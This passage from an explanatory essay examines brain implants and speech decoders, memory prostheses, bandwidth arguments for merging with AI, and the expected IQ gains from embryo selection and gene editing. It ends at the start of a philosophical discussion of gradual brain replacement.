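Decoders also go out of date, because the electrodes shift slightly and the brain's activity varies from day to day. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company then trained software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable, and some participants now need only ten minutes a week. In one experiment, engineers transferred a model from one participant to another, changing only 1% of it, and it still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder, according to The News International's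 *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. If other laboratories can repeat this, people's brains must represent movement in fairly similar ways.

### What the trials have found

Neuralink reports cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. In a common version of the measure, a participant who makes $C$ correct and $I$ incorrect selections among $N$ targets in $t$ seconds scores

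$$B = \frac{(C - I)\,\log_2(N-1)}{t}$$

Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second and that several of its participants have reached this range. In October 2026 it announced a record of 11.32 bits a second, up from 10.39. On a grid of 1,024 squares, where each correct selection is worth about 10 bits, that would mean one correct selection every 0.9 seconds. These are all the company's own figures, and Chip.pl warns against comparing them with other laboratories' results because the tasks and calculations differ.

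This is a huge gain for someone who cannot move. But the record is between 13% and 42% higher than an average mouse user's score at clicking on squares, which is too small an improvement to justify brain surgery for someone with a working hand.

Speech decoding has improved faster. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a Stanford trial in which software decoded the attempted speech of Pat Bennett, who has the motor neuron disease ALS. According to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*, she first spent about 25 four-hour sessions repeating sentences, and the software still got nearly a quarter of her words wrong.

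A team at the University of California, Davis, then needed far less training data, as Card and colleagues (2024) report in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. They started with 30 minutes of recordings from one man with ALS. After another 1.4 hours of training the next day, their system got 90.2% of his words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and it later sustained 97.5% accuracy over 8.4 months. The man, Casey Harrell, estimates that he uses it 70 hours a week, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*.

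Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute comes from one participant's first week, according to *«Телепатия»* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The table also includes a typing implant from the academic BrainGate group that decodes attempted finger movements. Scientific American covers it in *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

| System | Participants | Words a minute | Words wrong | Who measured it |
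|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, attempted speech | 1 | 62 | 23.8% | Academic team |
| UC Davis, attempted speech | 1 | about 32 | 2.5% | Academic team |
| BrainGate, attempted typing | 2 | 22 (faster participant) | 1.6% (same participant) | Academic team |
| Neuralink, speech | 1 | 75 | 5.8% | Company |

Neuralink's number is impressive, but Harrell was talking at his own pace in ordinary conversation, so the table does not show that Neuralink has the better device. One good week in one person is also weak evidence of how other users would do.

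Some newer systems skip text and produce a voice directly. In November 2026 the UC Davis team reported a delay of only 10 milliseconds and, after reanalysing its data, raised its figure for the share of words listeners could make out to 94%. A former singer with ALS used the technology to sing a scale. Johnson notes in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* that outside experts still want real-time tests. In September, Paradromics (2026), a competitor of Neuralink, announced that its first participant had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren.

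Speech decoding depends on the person trying to speak, or at least deliberately imagining it. To train its decoder for one participant, Kenneth Shock, Neuralink had him speak aloud, then mouth the words silently, then only imagine them, as the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα reported in *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε!* (2026). The implant does not pick up spontaneous thoughts or memories, according to iXBT's *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026).

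*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) reports on four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. When they imagined sentences drawn from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. It could also pick up traces of numbers when participants silently counted shapes, though nobody had asked them to imagine speaking. This is one reason lawmakers have taken an interest in neural data. But silent counting is very close to speech, so the result doesn't show that the same electrodes could detect what someone believes.

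In October 2026, Neuralink tested its Grok prototype, which is built on speech decoding, over 72 hours at a participant's home. The participant thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, an AI made by another of Musk's companies, carries it out on his computer. Tesla Mag notes that Neuralink published no speed or accuracy figures. Based on the published description, Grok appears to receive only the words he chooses to send, so he is having an ordinary conversation with it.

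### Why writing a thought is harder

An electrode writes to the brain by passing small pulses of current that make nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants do this to the hearing nerve, and hundreds of thousands of people hear with them. They work well partly because the nerve's code is simple. Fibres from different places along the inner ear carry different pitches, so engineers know which electrode should produce a high note.

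Stimulating the brain itself can also produce sensations. Flesher and colleagues (2021) gave one paralysed man a robotic arm and, whenever its fingers touched an object, stimulated the part of his cortex that handles touch. His median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The same year, Fernández and colleagues placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman, who saw spots of light and could recognise some letters made from them. Neuralink has a similar project, Blindsight, but by late October 2026 it had given no date for a human trial.

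A touch on the finger is much easier to write into the brain than a thought such as "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal". Engineers can train a decoder because they know what they asked the participant to try to do. But they can't get an example of what Ruth's neurons would do if she knew a fact she has never learned. They can't find the pattern by trial and error either. Even if each of 1,024 electrodes could only be on or off, there would be $2^{1024}$ patterns, or about $10^{308}$, and the right one might need neurons that no electrode reaches.

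Stimulation is also hard to aim. A pulse of current excites many of the cells around the electrode's tip, along with fibres passing through to elsewhere, whereas a memory probably depends on particular cells scattered over several areas. Mistakes are harder to fix too. A participant who sees a decoder move the cursor the wrong way can steer it back, but if a device gave Ruth a false memory, she might have no sign that it was false.

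An AI can get around all these problems by telling people things. It could speak the name Ruth is trying to remember through an earpiece, and the information would reach her brain through her hearing. Writing the name directly into her brain is worth the trouble only if it matters that the name arrives as a memory, perhaps because she needs hundreds of such facts at once while following an argument. Receiving facts as memories may well affect the kind of mind Ruth ends up with, but no experiment has yet compared the two methods.

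### Memory prostheses

Researchers have come closest to an artificial memory in patients with epilepsy, because surgeons already place electrodes in these patients' brains to find where seizures start. Hampson and colleagues (2018) used such electrodes in eight patients to record neurons in two neighbouring regions of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. The patients looked at pictures and later tried to pick them out. The researchers used a statistical model to learn how firing in the first region led to firing in the second when patients remembered correctly.

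In later tests, the model used activity in the first region to predict what the second should do, and the second region was stimulated with that pattern. Patients' memory scores rose by about 35% over their own baseline. The patient's own brain provides the right pattern, so researchers don't have to find it. The device helped patients store pictures they were already looking at, but it held no memories itself.

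Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to writing content. They stimulated fourteen patients with fixed patterns, each derived for a category of picture, such as animals or tools. Memory performance changed noticeably in about 22% of cases, and in almost 40% among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Not all of these changes were improvements, and a category such as "animal" is very coarse content to write.

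The timing and pattern of stimulation seem to matter a lot. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated 25 patients only when a decoder judged that they were about to fail to store a word, and recall improved by about 15%. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without such guidance, and memory got worse. All these trials were short and took place in hospital with people whose brains were not typical, so it is too early to expect the same gains in a healthy person over years.

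Replacement, the fourth degree of joining, has got further in animals. Berger and colleagues (2011) used a drug to disrupt the hippocampus of rats that had learned a memory task, then used a device to supply the patterns of activity that the disrupted circuit should have produced. The rats did substantially better with the device on. The device did the work of a biological part, but only in one circuit, for one task, and using patterns based on that circuit's activity when it was healthy.

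Biological replacement parts are further along, since surgeons have transplanted lab-grown neurons into people with Parkinson's disease. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a related patent that Neuralink received on 17 November 2026. It covers neurons that would be grown outside the body and laid on the cortex, where they would extend into the brain. Light would make the neurons fire, and a camera or electrodes would read their activity. The transplanted cells would serve as a connection to the brain and wouldn't take over the work of lost tissue. The patent also doesn't show that the interface works.

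### Does bandwidth matter?

Musk's case for merging with AI rests largely on bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries each second. He thinks people communicate too slowly to keep up with AI and that implants can fix this. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Neuralink would reach 100 bits a second, then a thousand, and perhaps a megabit within five years, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. In October 2026 he wrote that output would far exceed the fastest speech or typing "in a few years", but he gave no figure.

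Present speech implants are nowhere near this. English text carries about one bit per character, because a reader who knows the language can guess much of what comes next. Counting six characters a word, including the space, gives

$$\text{bits per second} \approx \frac{\text{words per minute} \times 6 \times 1}{60} = \frac{\text{words per minute}}{10}$$

At 6 bits a word, 75 words a minute is about 7.5 bits a second, and somewhat less after errors. Ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute, is about 15 bits a second, and Neuralink's speech target of 140 words a minute would be 14. A megabit a second would be about 88,000 times the company's record for cursor control.

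The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think the brain itself limits how fast a person can exchange information with a computer. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimated that people produce around 10 bits of information a second whether they are typing, talking, playing video games or solving puzzles at speed, even though their senses take in about a billion. They predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same rate, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead. If they are right, an implant with a higher data rate would do little to speed up communication between a brain and an AI.

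Neuralink's cursor results fit this estimate, since participants who move the cursor without using their hands score about as well as people using a mouse. Someone might object that this match is only limited support, because both groups still have to find each target by eye.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) replied that the estimate leaves out most of what the body does, including the fine adjustments the brain continually and unconsciously makes during skilled movement. This is a fair objection to 10 bits a second as a figure for everything the brain sends out. It helps Musk's case less, because the extra information is mostly about muscles, so an AI would learn little from it about what the person thinks.

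The estimate also depends on how much the listener can predict. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second. Their figure is more than twice the one above because they assumed that the listener predicts each syllable only from the one before. By either estimate, speech carries tens of bits a second, far less than a million.

In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims more than 200 bits a second for its implant. The company got this result before its human trial, by playing sequences of tones to sheep and identifying the tones from activity in their auditory cortex. The result shows that electrodes can extract information much faster than people talk. But the sheep were not choosing the tones, so the test did not measure how fast anyone can decide what to say.

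A low data rate also matters less when the machine at the other end is capable. "Book me on the 9.15 train to Leeds" takes about 35 bits, or five seconds at 75 words a minute, and an AI agent can do the rest. The brain's slowness becomes a more serious limit when the person has to check what the agent did.

Zheng and Meister measured what leaves the brain as behaviour, but the parts of a brain exchange far more than that among themselves. About 200 million fibres join its two halves. After surgeons cut most of these fibres to treat epilepsy, people talk and act normally most of the time, but in experiments each half can act on information that the other lacks. To help form Ruth's thoughts, her program may need a link to her that is more like those fibres than like speech. Neuralink's implant has one electrode for every 200,000 of those fibres, and nobody knows how many electrodes would be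 enough.

So Musk may be right that a real merge needs a much wider link, even if his argument about slow communication is weak. His forecasts, however, are about output from the brain. A program that took part in Ruth's thinking would also have to write to her brain at high speed, and implants have made less progress in writing to the brain than in reading from it.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, Altman's company, wants to reach much more of the brain without putting anything into its tissue. Its staff say they will connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). The company has raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI sees brain interfaces as a more natural way for people to interact with AI, according to The Decoder's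 *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*.

The plan is based on ultrasound, which penetrates many centimetres of brain, whereas today's electrodes go in only a few millimetres and detect only the neurons beside them. Sumner Norman, one of the founders, told Core Memory that ultrasound can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. In the mapped human sample, a cube of that size would hold about 16 neurons, so the device would detect small groups of cells rather than single ones.

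Existing ultrasound methods mostly detect blood flow, which rises a second or more after neurons fire. At 75 words a minute, a new word comes every 0.8 seconds, so a speech decoder that relied on blood flow would always lag. Merge Labs therefore wants to put engineered proteins into neurons to give ultrasound a clearer signal of what each cell is doing. The company has not said how it would deliver them. Gene therapy is the likely method, but Core Memory points out that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that making a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

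The research so far is mostly groundwork. Mikhail Shapiro, another founder, has published many papers on using sound to image and control cells. Rabut and colleagues (2024), a team that included Shapiro and Norman, imaged one man's brain activity through a plastic window in his skull while he played a simple video game and strummed a guitar. Forest Neurotech, the nonprofit from which Merge Labs grew, built an ultrasound device that detects activity deeper in the brain than electrodes do. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the full combination of ultrasound and engineered proteins in a person.

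Even if the approach works, it would help much more with reading brain activity than with changing it. Ultrasound can change brain activity, but it usually affects several cubic millimetres at once, each containing around 16,000 neurons. Alex Blania, a co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

### Surgery, decay and the missing healthy volunteers

Implant surgery has gone well so far. Placing the Paradromics device took four hours. Neuralink's first British patient moved a cursor and went home the day after his operation, according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. In January 2026, when it had 21 participants, Neuralink said it had recorded no serious adverse effects from the device.

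That is encouraging, but 21 people is a small sample. If each person's true risk of a serious problem is $p$, the chance of seeing none among 21 people is $(1-p)^{21}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ exceeds about 13%. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that many ALS patients might accept but few healthy people would. The older BrainGate trials are more reassuring. Rubin and colleagues (2023) followed 14 participants for more than 12,000 days in total and found six serious device-related events, but no deaths or brain infections from the device.

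Keeping the electrodes working is harder. After Arbaugh's surgery in 2024, many of the threads pulled out of his brain, and Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that only 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working. In the second participant, about 400 of 1,024 worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink changed its methods and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It now plans to increase the number of electrodes from about 1,000 to 3,000 and to hold the threads in place better. Scar tissue can still weaken the signals over the years, and nobody has had a Neuralink implant for three years yet. If Ruth received hers at forty, she would probably need several replacements before she was ninety, and each would require another operation.

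In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial called LINK. Companies normally need a pivotal trial before they can apply to sell a device. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) describes it as a trial for people with ALS. Permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and the company hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

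No trial has yet put an implant into healthy people to make them think better. Neuralink intends to explore elective implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe, according to Contrary Research. A regulator would struggle to approve such a trial now, because healthy volunteers would bear all the surgical risk for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated in any patient. An implant can give a voice to someone who cannot speak, but researchers would have to show that it helps healthy volunteers more than the phone and good AI system they can already use.

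## How much could embryo selection and gene editing raise intelligence?

Parents can already buy embryo selection, and it doesn't require surgery on a healthy brain. A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo after about five days, and sends the cells to a company that reads the DNA and ranks the embryos. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection costs between $50,000 and $200,000, and hundreds of children had been born after such screening by 2025.

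None of this could help Ruth, whose DNA was settled long before her accident. The gains would go to children. How much those children could later contribute to emulation or implants depends on how much cleverer they would be, and how soon.

### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score is a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. To build one for intelligence, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each of millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs, they check whether those with more copies of one version do slightly better on the test. Each variant gets a weight $w_j$, adjusted so that neighbouring variants that people usually inherit together don't count twice. A person or embryo with $x_j$ copies of variant $j$ (0, 1 or 2) then has the score

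$$S = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

A variant can have a large weight without affecting the brain. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that people who are genetically alike tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. If a variant with no effect on the brain happens to be common where the schools are good, it will predict good test results. Parents who did well at school also give their children their DNA and a house full of books, and a study of unrelated people cannot easily separate the two effects.

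Comparing siblings mostly solves this problem. Full siblings usually share a home, and chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a variant each child receives. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on the test, the DNA itself is probably responsible. Sibling comparisons also suit embryo selection because a couple's embryos are all potential siblings. Most studies nevertheless compare unrelated people (Lin, 2026, *What do polygenic scores really predict?*).

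### What an IQ score leaves out

IQ tests contain problems in vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and pattern-finding. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call what the results have in common general cognitive ability. It predicts success at school and work fairly well. It doesn't cover kindness, nor does it cover curiosity, persistence, originality or judgement about which problems are worth solving, all of which matter a lot in research.

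An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Someone who scores 140 is ahead of more than 99% of people, but that doesn't make them twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

Genetic studies rarely use a full IQ test. Much of the evidence below relies on a 13-question test that takes a few minutes. Many participants in UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers, took this test. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.61.

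### Calculating the gain

Suppose a couple has $n$ embryos and picks the one with the highest polygenic score. Compared with picking at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

$$\text{gain} = e_n \times 15 \times r \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}$$

Here $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. It rises slowly, from 1.16 for five embryos to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. The correlation between the score and the trait is $r$, and $r^2$ is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains. The last factor is needed because one couple's embryos have half the genetic variance of the population, so their standard deviation is the population's times the square root of one half, about 0.71.

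For ten embryos and a score that explains 16% of the variance, $r$ is 0.4 and the gain is

$$1.54 \times 15 \times 0.4 \times 0.71 \approx 6.5$$

That assumes the best embryo becomes a baby, and often it won't. Suppose each of the ten embryos has an even chance, and the parents try them in order, from best to worst, until one works. They end up with the best of the embryos that could have worked, which on average is five of the ten. The expected gain for couples who end up with a baby falls to about 4.7 points.

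Ten embryos is also an optimistic assumption, since a typical cycle produces around five viable ones. If each has a 50% chance of becoming a baby, the expected gain is about 2.8 points. Couples can repeat the cycle to get more embryos, but each cycle costs thousands of dollars and requires weeks of hormone injections.

Better genetic scores would increase the gain from embryo selection, up to a limit. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models the losses in IVF in detail and also calculates that limit. Common variants seemed to account for at least a third of the variance in existing intelligence scores. With ten embryos and before any losses, a genetic score that captured all of that variance would add about 9 points, compared with about 3 for the best score available in 2016.

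### How good are the scores?

The first careful estimate, by Karavani and colleagues (2019), was discouraging. They simulated embryos from real people's genomes and found an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos and 3 from choosing among ten. By the formula, that corresponds to a score explaining around 4% of the variance. They also tested scores for height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of them. The study concluded that selection would achieve little, as Williams reported in *Selecting Embryos for IQ, Height Not Currently Practical*.

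The strongest newer evidence comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. In 2026 its researchers reported results from 4,642 sibling pairs in UK Biobank whom they had excluded from the data used to build the score. The score correlated with test results at 0.41 across the whole sample, accounting for 16.4% of the variance, and at 0.36 between siblings, accounting for about 13%. A smaller test on 736 pairs of American children aged nine and ten gave a similar result.

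Herasight then corrected for the imprecision of the 13-question test. Dividing 0.355, the sibling figure before rounding, by the square root of the test's reliability, which is 0.607, gives 0.456, the estimated correlation with the ability the test is meant to measure. This correction is standard, and it is fair here because parents presumably care about the ability rather than the score on a short test. It assumes that a better test would measure the same ability more precisely. The uncorrected and corrected figures imply gains of 5.8 and 7.4 points from ten embryos, on either side of the 6.5 above. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gave 6 to 9 points for Herasight's predictor, which is roughly what the formula gives for six to twenty embryos if every embryo would become a baby.

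The predictions are much better than they were in 2019. But all of the researchers hold equity in Herasight, and they withheld the algorithm as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can check the main figure. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejection for that reason. The researchers also ran the same tests on a weaker score built from published results, which gives some reassurance about the method.

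Other researchers have found a much larger drop between siblings. According to *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, earlier scores predicted up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Lin and colleagues compared siblings and found that about half of the predictive power came from differences between families. In Herasight's data, the correlation fell by only 12%. One possible reason is that Herasight left out data on years of schooling, which depends heavily on family background. If Herasight's score lost half of its explained variance between siblings, the gain from ten embryos would be 4.7 points before any losses.

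Ancestry makes a bigger difference. Herasight built its score from people of European descent. In the American sample, the score kept 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans (only 136 people). At those rates, a gain of 6.5 points would shrink to about 4.3 and 3.8 points, respectively.

Some of the criticism is less persuasive. Sasha Gusev, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, notes in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* that the average polygenic score across 813 traits explained only 1.6% of the variance. That is a good reason to distrust such scores in general, but researchers have far more data on cognitive ability than on most of those traits, and the Herasight result is about ten times higher.

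Selecting for intelligence might also increase unwanted traits. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) cites analyses linking selection for educational success to more bipolar disorder. Herasight looked for side effects among about 5,600 to 5,900 children and found mostly good ones, such as fewer symptoms of attention disorders and fewer psychotic-like experiences. But bipolar disorder usually starts after age ten, so these children were too young to show whether selection raises the risk of it.

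### The claim of 14 points

In November 2026, TGCOM24's *Embrioni selezionati per quoziente intellettivo?* and other news reports said that an AI model could "optimise" embryos by up to 14 IQ points. The figure comes from Nucleus Genomics, a New York company whose founder, Kian Sadeghi, had announced a set of models called Vitruvian that September. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) traced the figure to the company's whitepaper, which gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos.

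Without a test, though, parents would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the benefit is half the gap, or about 7 points, as the whitepaper acknowledges. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variance between siblings, after a correction for the test's reliability like Herasight's. With that figure, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points and a gap of 14.2. The company's arithmetic is correct, but the comparison it advertises, with the worst embryo, overstates the benefit to parents.

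The 7-point estimate also assumes parents of European ancestry and ten embryos, any of which would become a baby if chosen. With five embryos that each have a 50% chance of becoming a baby, the expected gain is about 3 points. As for "optimising", Nucleus ranks embryos that the couple already has. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that this doesn't improve any embryo's DNA.

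Selecting embryos by a genetic score can also raise IQ on average even if the score often ranks individual embryos wrongly. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Suppose a couple has two embryos, and siblings' IQs have half the variance of the population's. With a score that explains 19% of the variance, the higher-scoring embryo would grow into the higher-IQ child about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the couple chose at random.

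The American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls this kind of screening a "nascent and unproven technology" and advises doctors not to use it clinically. Merchant, a scholar whom UC Davis interviewed, says the evidence suggests that it doesn't work. She is probably wrong about the average over thousands of families, but close to right for one couple who want to know how their child will turn out. The bioethicist Jim Tabery made much the same complaint to CBS News in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. One customer in that article said she had paid about $10,000 for screening.

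### Larger batches and lab-grown eggs

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much selection could raise IQ if couples had many more embryos. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. By the formula, this requires a score that explains half the variance in IQ, and no such score exists. The last column below scales their figures down for a score that explains 19% of the variance.

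| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom's gain | With a score explaining 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |
| Best of 10, five rounds in a row | under 65 | under about 40 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds in a row | under 130 | under about 80 |

The gain from selection grows slowly with the number of embryos. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles it, because embryos become much rarer with each further improvement.

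Repeated selection is more powerful than a single round. Technicians would pick the best embryos, derive stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. They would combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make a new batch, then select again. Each round recombines the favourable variants of the selected embryos, which a single large batch cannot do. The table gives a gain of up to 130 points for ten rounds of ten embryos, compared with 18.8 for the same hundred embryos in a single batch. Because embryos would not have to grow up before having offspring, Shulman and Bostrom thought that ten generations might take only a few years.

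Nobody can yet turn human stem cells into working eggs or sperm. Hikabe and colleagues (2016) grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish and obtained live pups, but the human work is still early research. The best-known company working on it is Conception, backed by Altman, which wants to turn ordinary blood cells into eggs. Even if Conception succeeds, its eggs would have to be safe enough to make a baby, and repeated selection would need them to stay safe through many rounds of growth in the laboratory, where cells accumulate mutations. People would also have to want a child conceived this way. The process needs DNA from several couples to avoid inbreeding, so after ten rounds each donor would be a distant ancestor of the child and nobody would be its genetic parent in the usual sense.

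There are also good reasons to doubt the largest numbers in the table. An IQ of 165 is rare, but about 60,000 people alive today should have one that high. An IQ of 230 would be 8.7 standard deviations above average, or roughly one person in 450 quadrillion, and only about 120 billion people have ever been born. No test could measure a score that high, and it isn't clear what it would mean.

The weights could fail well before that. Researchers estimate them from people who carry an ordinary mixture of variants, and assume that the effects simply add up. That works within the range they have studied, but it may not work for someone who has nearly every favourable variant at once, if some of them have overlapping effects or interfere with each other. Many variants in a score are also only markers that sit near the variants with real effects. Each round of shuffling separates some markers from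 those variants, so the score would become less accurate with every generation unless researchers identified the variants that cause the effects.

Animal breeding is the best evidence on the other side, because breeders have moved traits far outside their original range by adding up small genetic effects. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. But breeders could weigh every generation and discard birds with problems, and even so, heavy modern chickens are prone to heart and leg problems. Ten rounds of selection on human embryos would be finished before anyone had tested a resulting adult.

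### Editing many variants at once

Embryo selection can only choose among the variants that the parents pass on, whereas gene editing could in principle put a favourable variant anywhere in the genome. Visscher and colleagues (2025) modelled the effects of editing ten variants for each of several common diseases. The predicted effects were very large. The lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes, for instance, fell from about 10% to well under 1%. They think the technology could become feasible within a few decades.

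But they modelled diseases, and intelligence is harder to change through editing. Thousands of variants influence it, and even the strongest common ones each shift IQ by only a fraction of a point. If each edit added a fifth of a point, 15 points would take 75 edits. Rare variants can have much bigger effects, but the known ones mostly lower intelligence, so correcting them helps only embryos that carry them.

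The statistics behind a polygenic score do not reliably identify which variant to edit. Selection works whether a variant is the cause or only a neighbour of the cause, because the embryo inherits both, but editing the neighbour has no effect. If half of the targets were neighbours, the same 15 points would take 150 edits.

Every edit also carries a risk. If each had a 1% chance of damaging something important elsewhere in the genome, the chance of at least one such accident would be $1 - 0.99^{75}$, or 53%, after 75 edits, and 78% after 150. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, which Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) found often led to the loss of part or all of a chromosome in human embryos. Newer editors avoid cutting both strands, but if an editor is still active after the embryo begins to divide, different cells can end up with different edits, and the few cells a clinic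 tests may not represent the rest. Many variants also affect more than one trait, so an edit meant to help reasoning could harm something else.

Shai Carmi, who led the 2019 study of embryo selection, joined Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell in a reply to Visscher and colleagues that called editing embryos to prevent disease unsafe and unproven. The modelling shows how much might be possible if editing were accurate and the causal variants were known, but at present neither is true for anything like 75 variants.

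The companies in this field are working on something much smaller. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company whose stated aim is to prevent diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis. Origin keeps frozen embryos from couples with serious inherited diseases. Its scientists extract stem cells from the embryos and test which gene editors might safely correct a disease-causing mutation. They also test editors designed with the help of AI on adult cells, including cells with a mutation that causes breast cancer. Cathy Tie, the chief executive, told NPR's reporter, "You're looking at the very first step." Preventive, in San Francisco, does similar research. Using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy is illegal in the US.

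The only widely known attempt to create gene-edited babies was in China. He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had used CRISPR to target a single gene in embryos that became babies, and he spent three years in prison.

### Waiting for the children

A child whose parents choose an embryo at the end of 2026 will be born in 2027. She will be 18 in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the merge. She might start research at 22, in 2049, but would more likely finish a doctorate first, in the mid-2050s. Repeated selection would take longer. If human eggs from stem cells were ready by 2035 and ten rounds took five years, the first children would be born around 2041 and would begin their careers in the 2060s. People who see enhanced humans as an alternative to building AI would have to wait at least that long.

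The number of such researchers also matters. If all of the roughly 100,000 babies born through IVF in the US each year came from selected embryos, with an average gain of 3 IQ points, and their parents were otherwise typical, about 256 of the babies would have IQs above 145, compared with 135 without selection. The country already produces nearly 5,000 such people a year, so this would add about 2.5%. A gain of 15 points would add over 2,000 a year, but with today's scores it would require choosing among a thousand embryos. A noticeable change in the supply of exceptional scientists therefore probably depends on lab-grown eggs.

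Those scientists would not necessarily study brains, since parents who choose an embryo can't choose the child's career. Still, whole brain emulation is a small enough field that a few more very able people could make a difference. They might find the rules by which synapses change, or write software that traces neurons with almost no errors. For implants, the most useful discovery would be how to write something as specific as a fact into a brain.

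Smarter researchers would not speed up some of the work. A cleverer engineer might design an electrode that lasts fifty years, but confirming that it lasts would still take decades of use in patients. By the time selected children are old enough to help, the people and AI systems already working on these problems will have had more than twenty years to solve them.

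## Would a person survive the gradual replacement of their brain?

In the story that opened this subject, Ruth's last neurons died during a conversation and she continued talking. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates the question of whether she survived into two. The first is whether whatever kept talking is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. The second is whether it is Ruth. An emulation could be fully conscious and still be a new person with her memories.

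Most philosophers who discuss this question start with gradual replacement, swapping a brain's parts for artificial ones a few at a time while the person stays awake and active. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes over its function and moves on to the next. Nobody can build such a device. To replace the brain's 86 billion neurons in ten years, a swarm of them would have to replace about 270 every second.

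### Would anyone still be conscious?

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Others think it depends on biology. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the functionalist side with two thought experiments. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) The fading qualia argument begins by supposing that functionalists are wrong. Applied to Ruth, it goes like this:

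1. Suppose that a silicon copy of Ruth's brain, whose parts affect one another exactly as her neurons do, would have no experiences at all.
2. Engineers could turn Ruth into that copy one neuron at a time, using chips that do just what the neurons did. She would behave in the same way at every stage.
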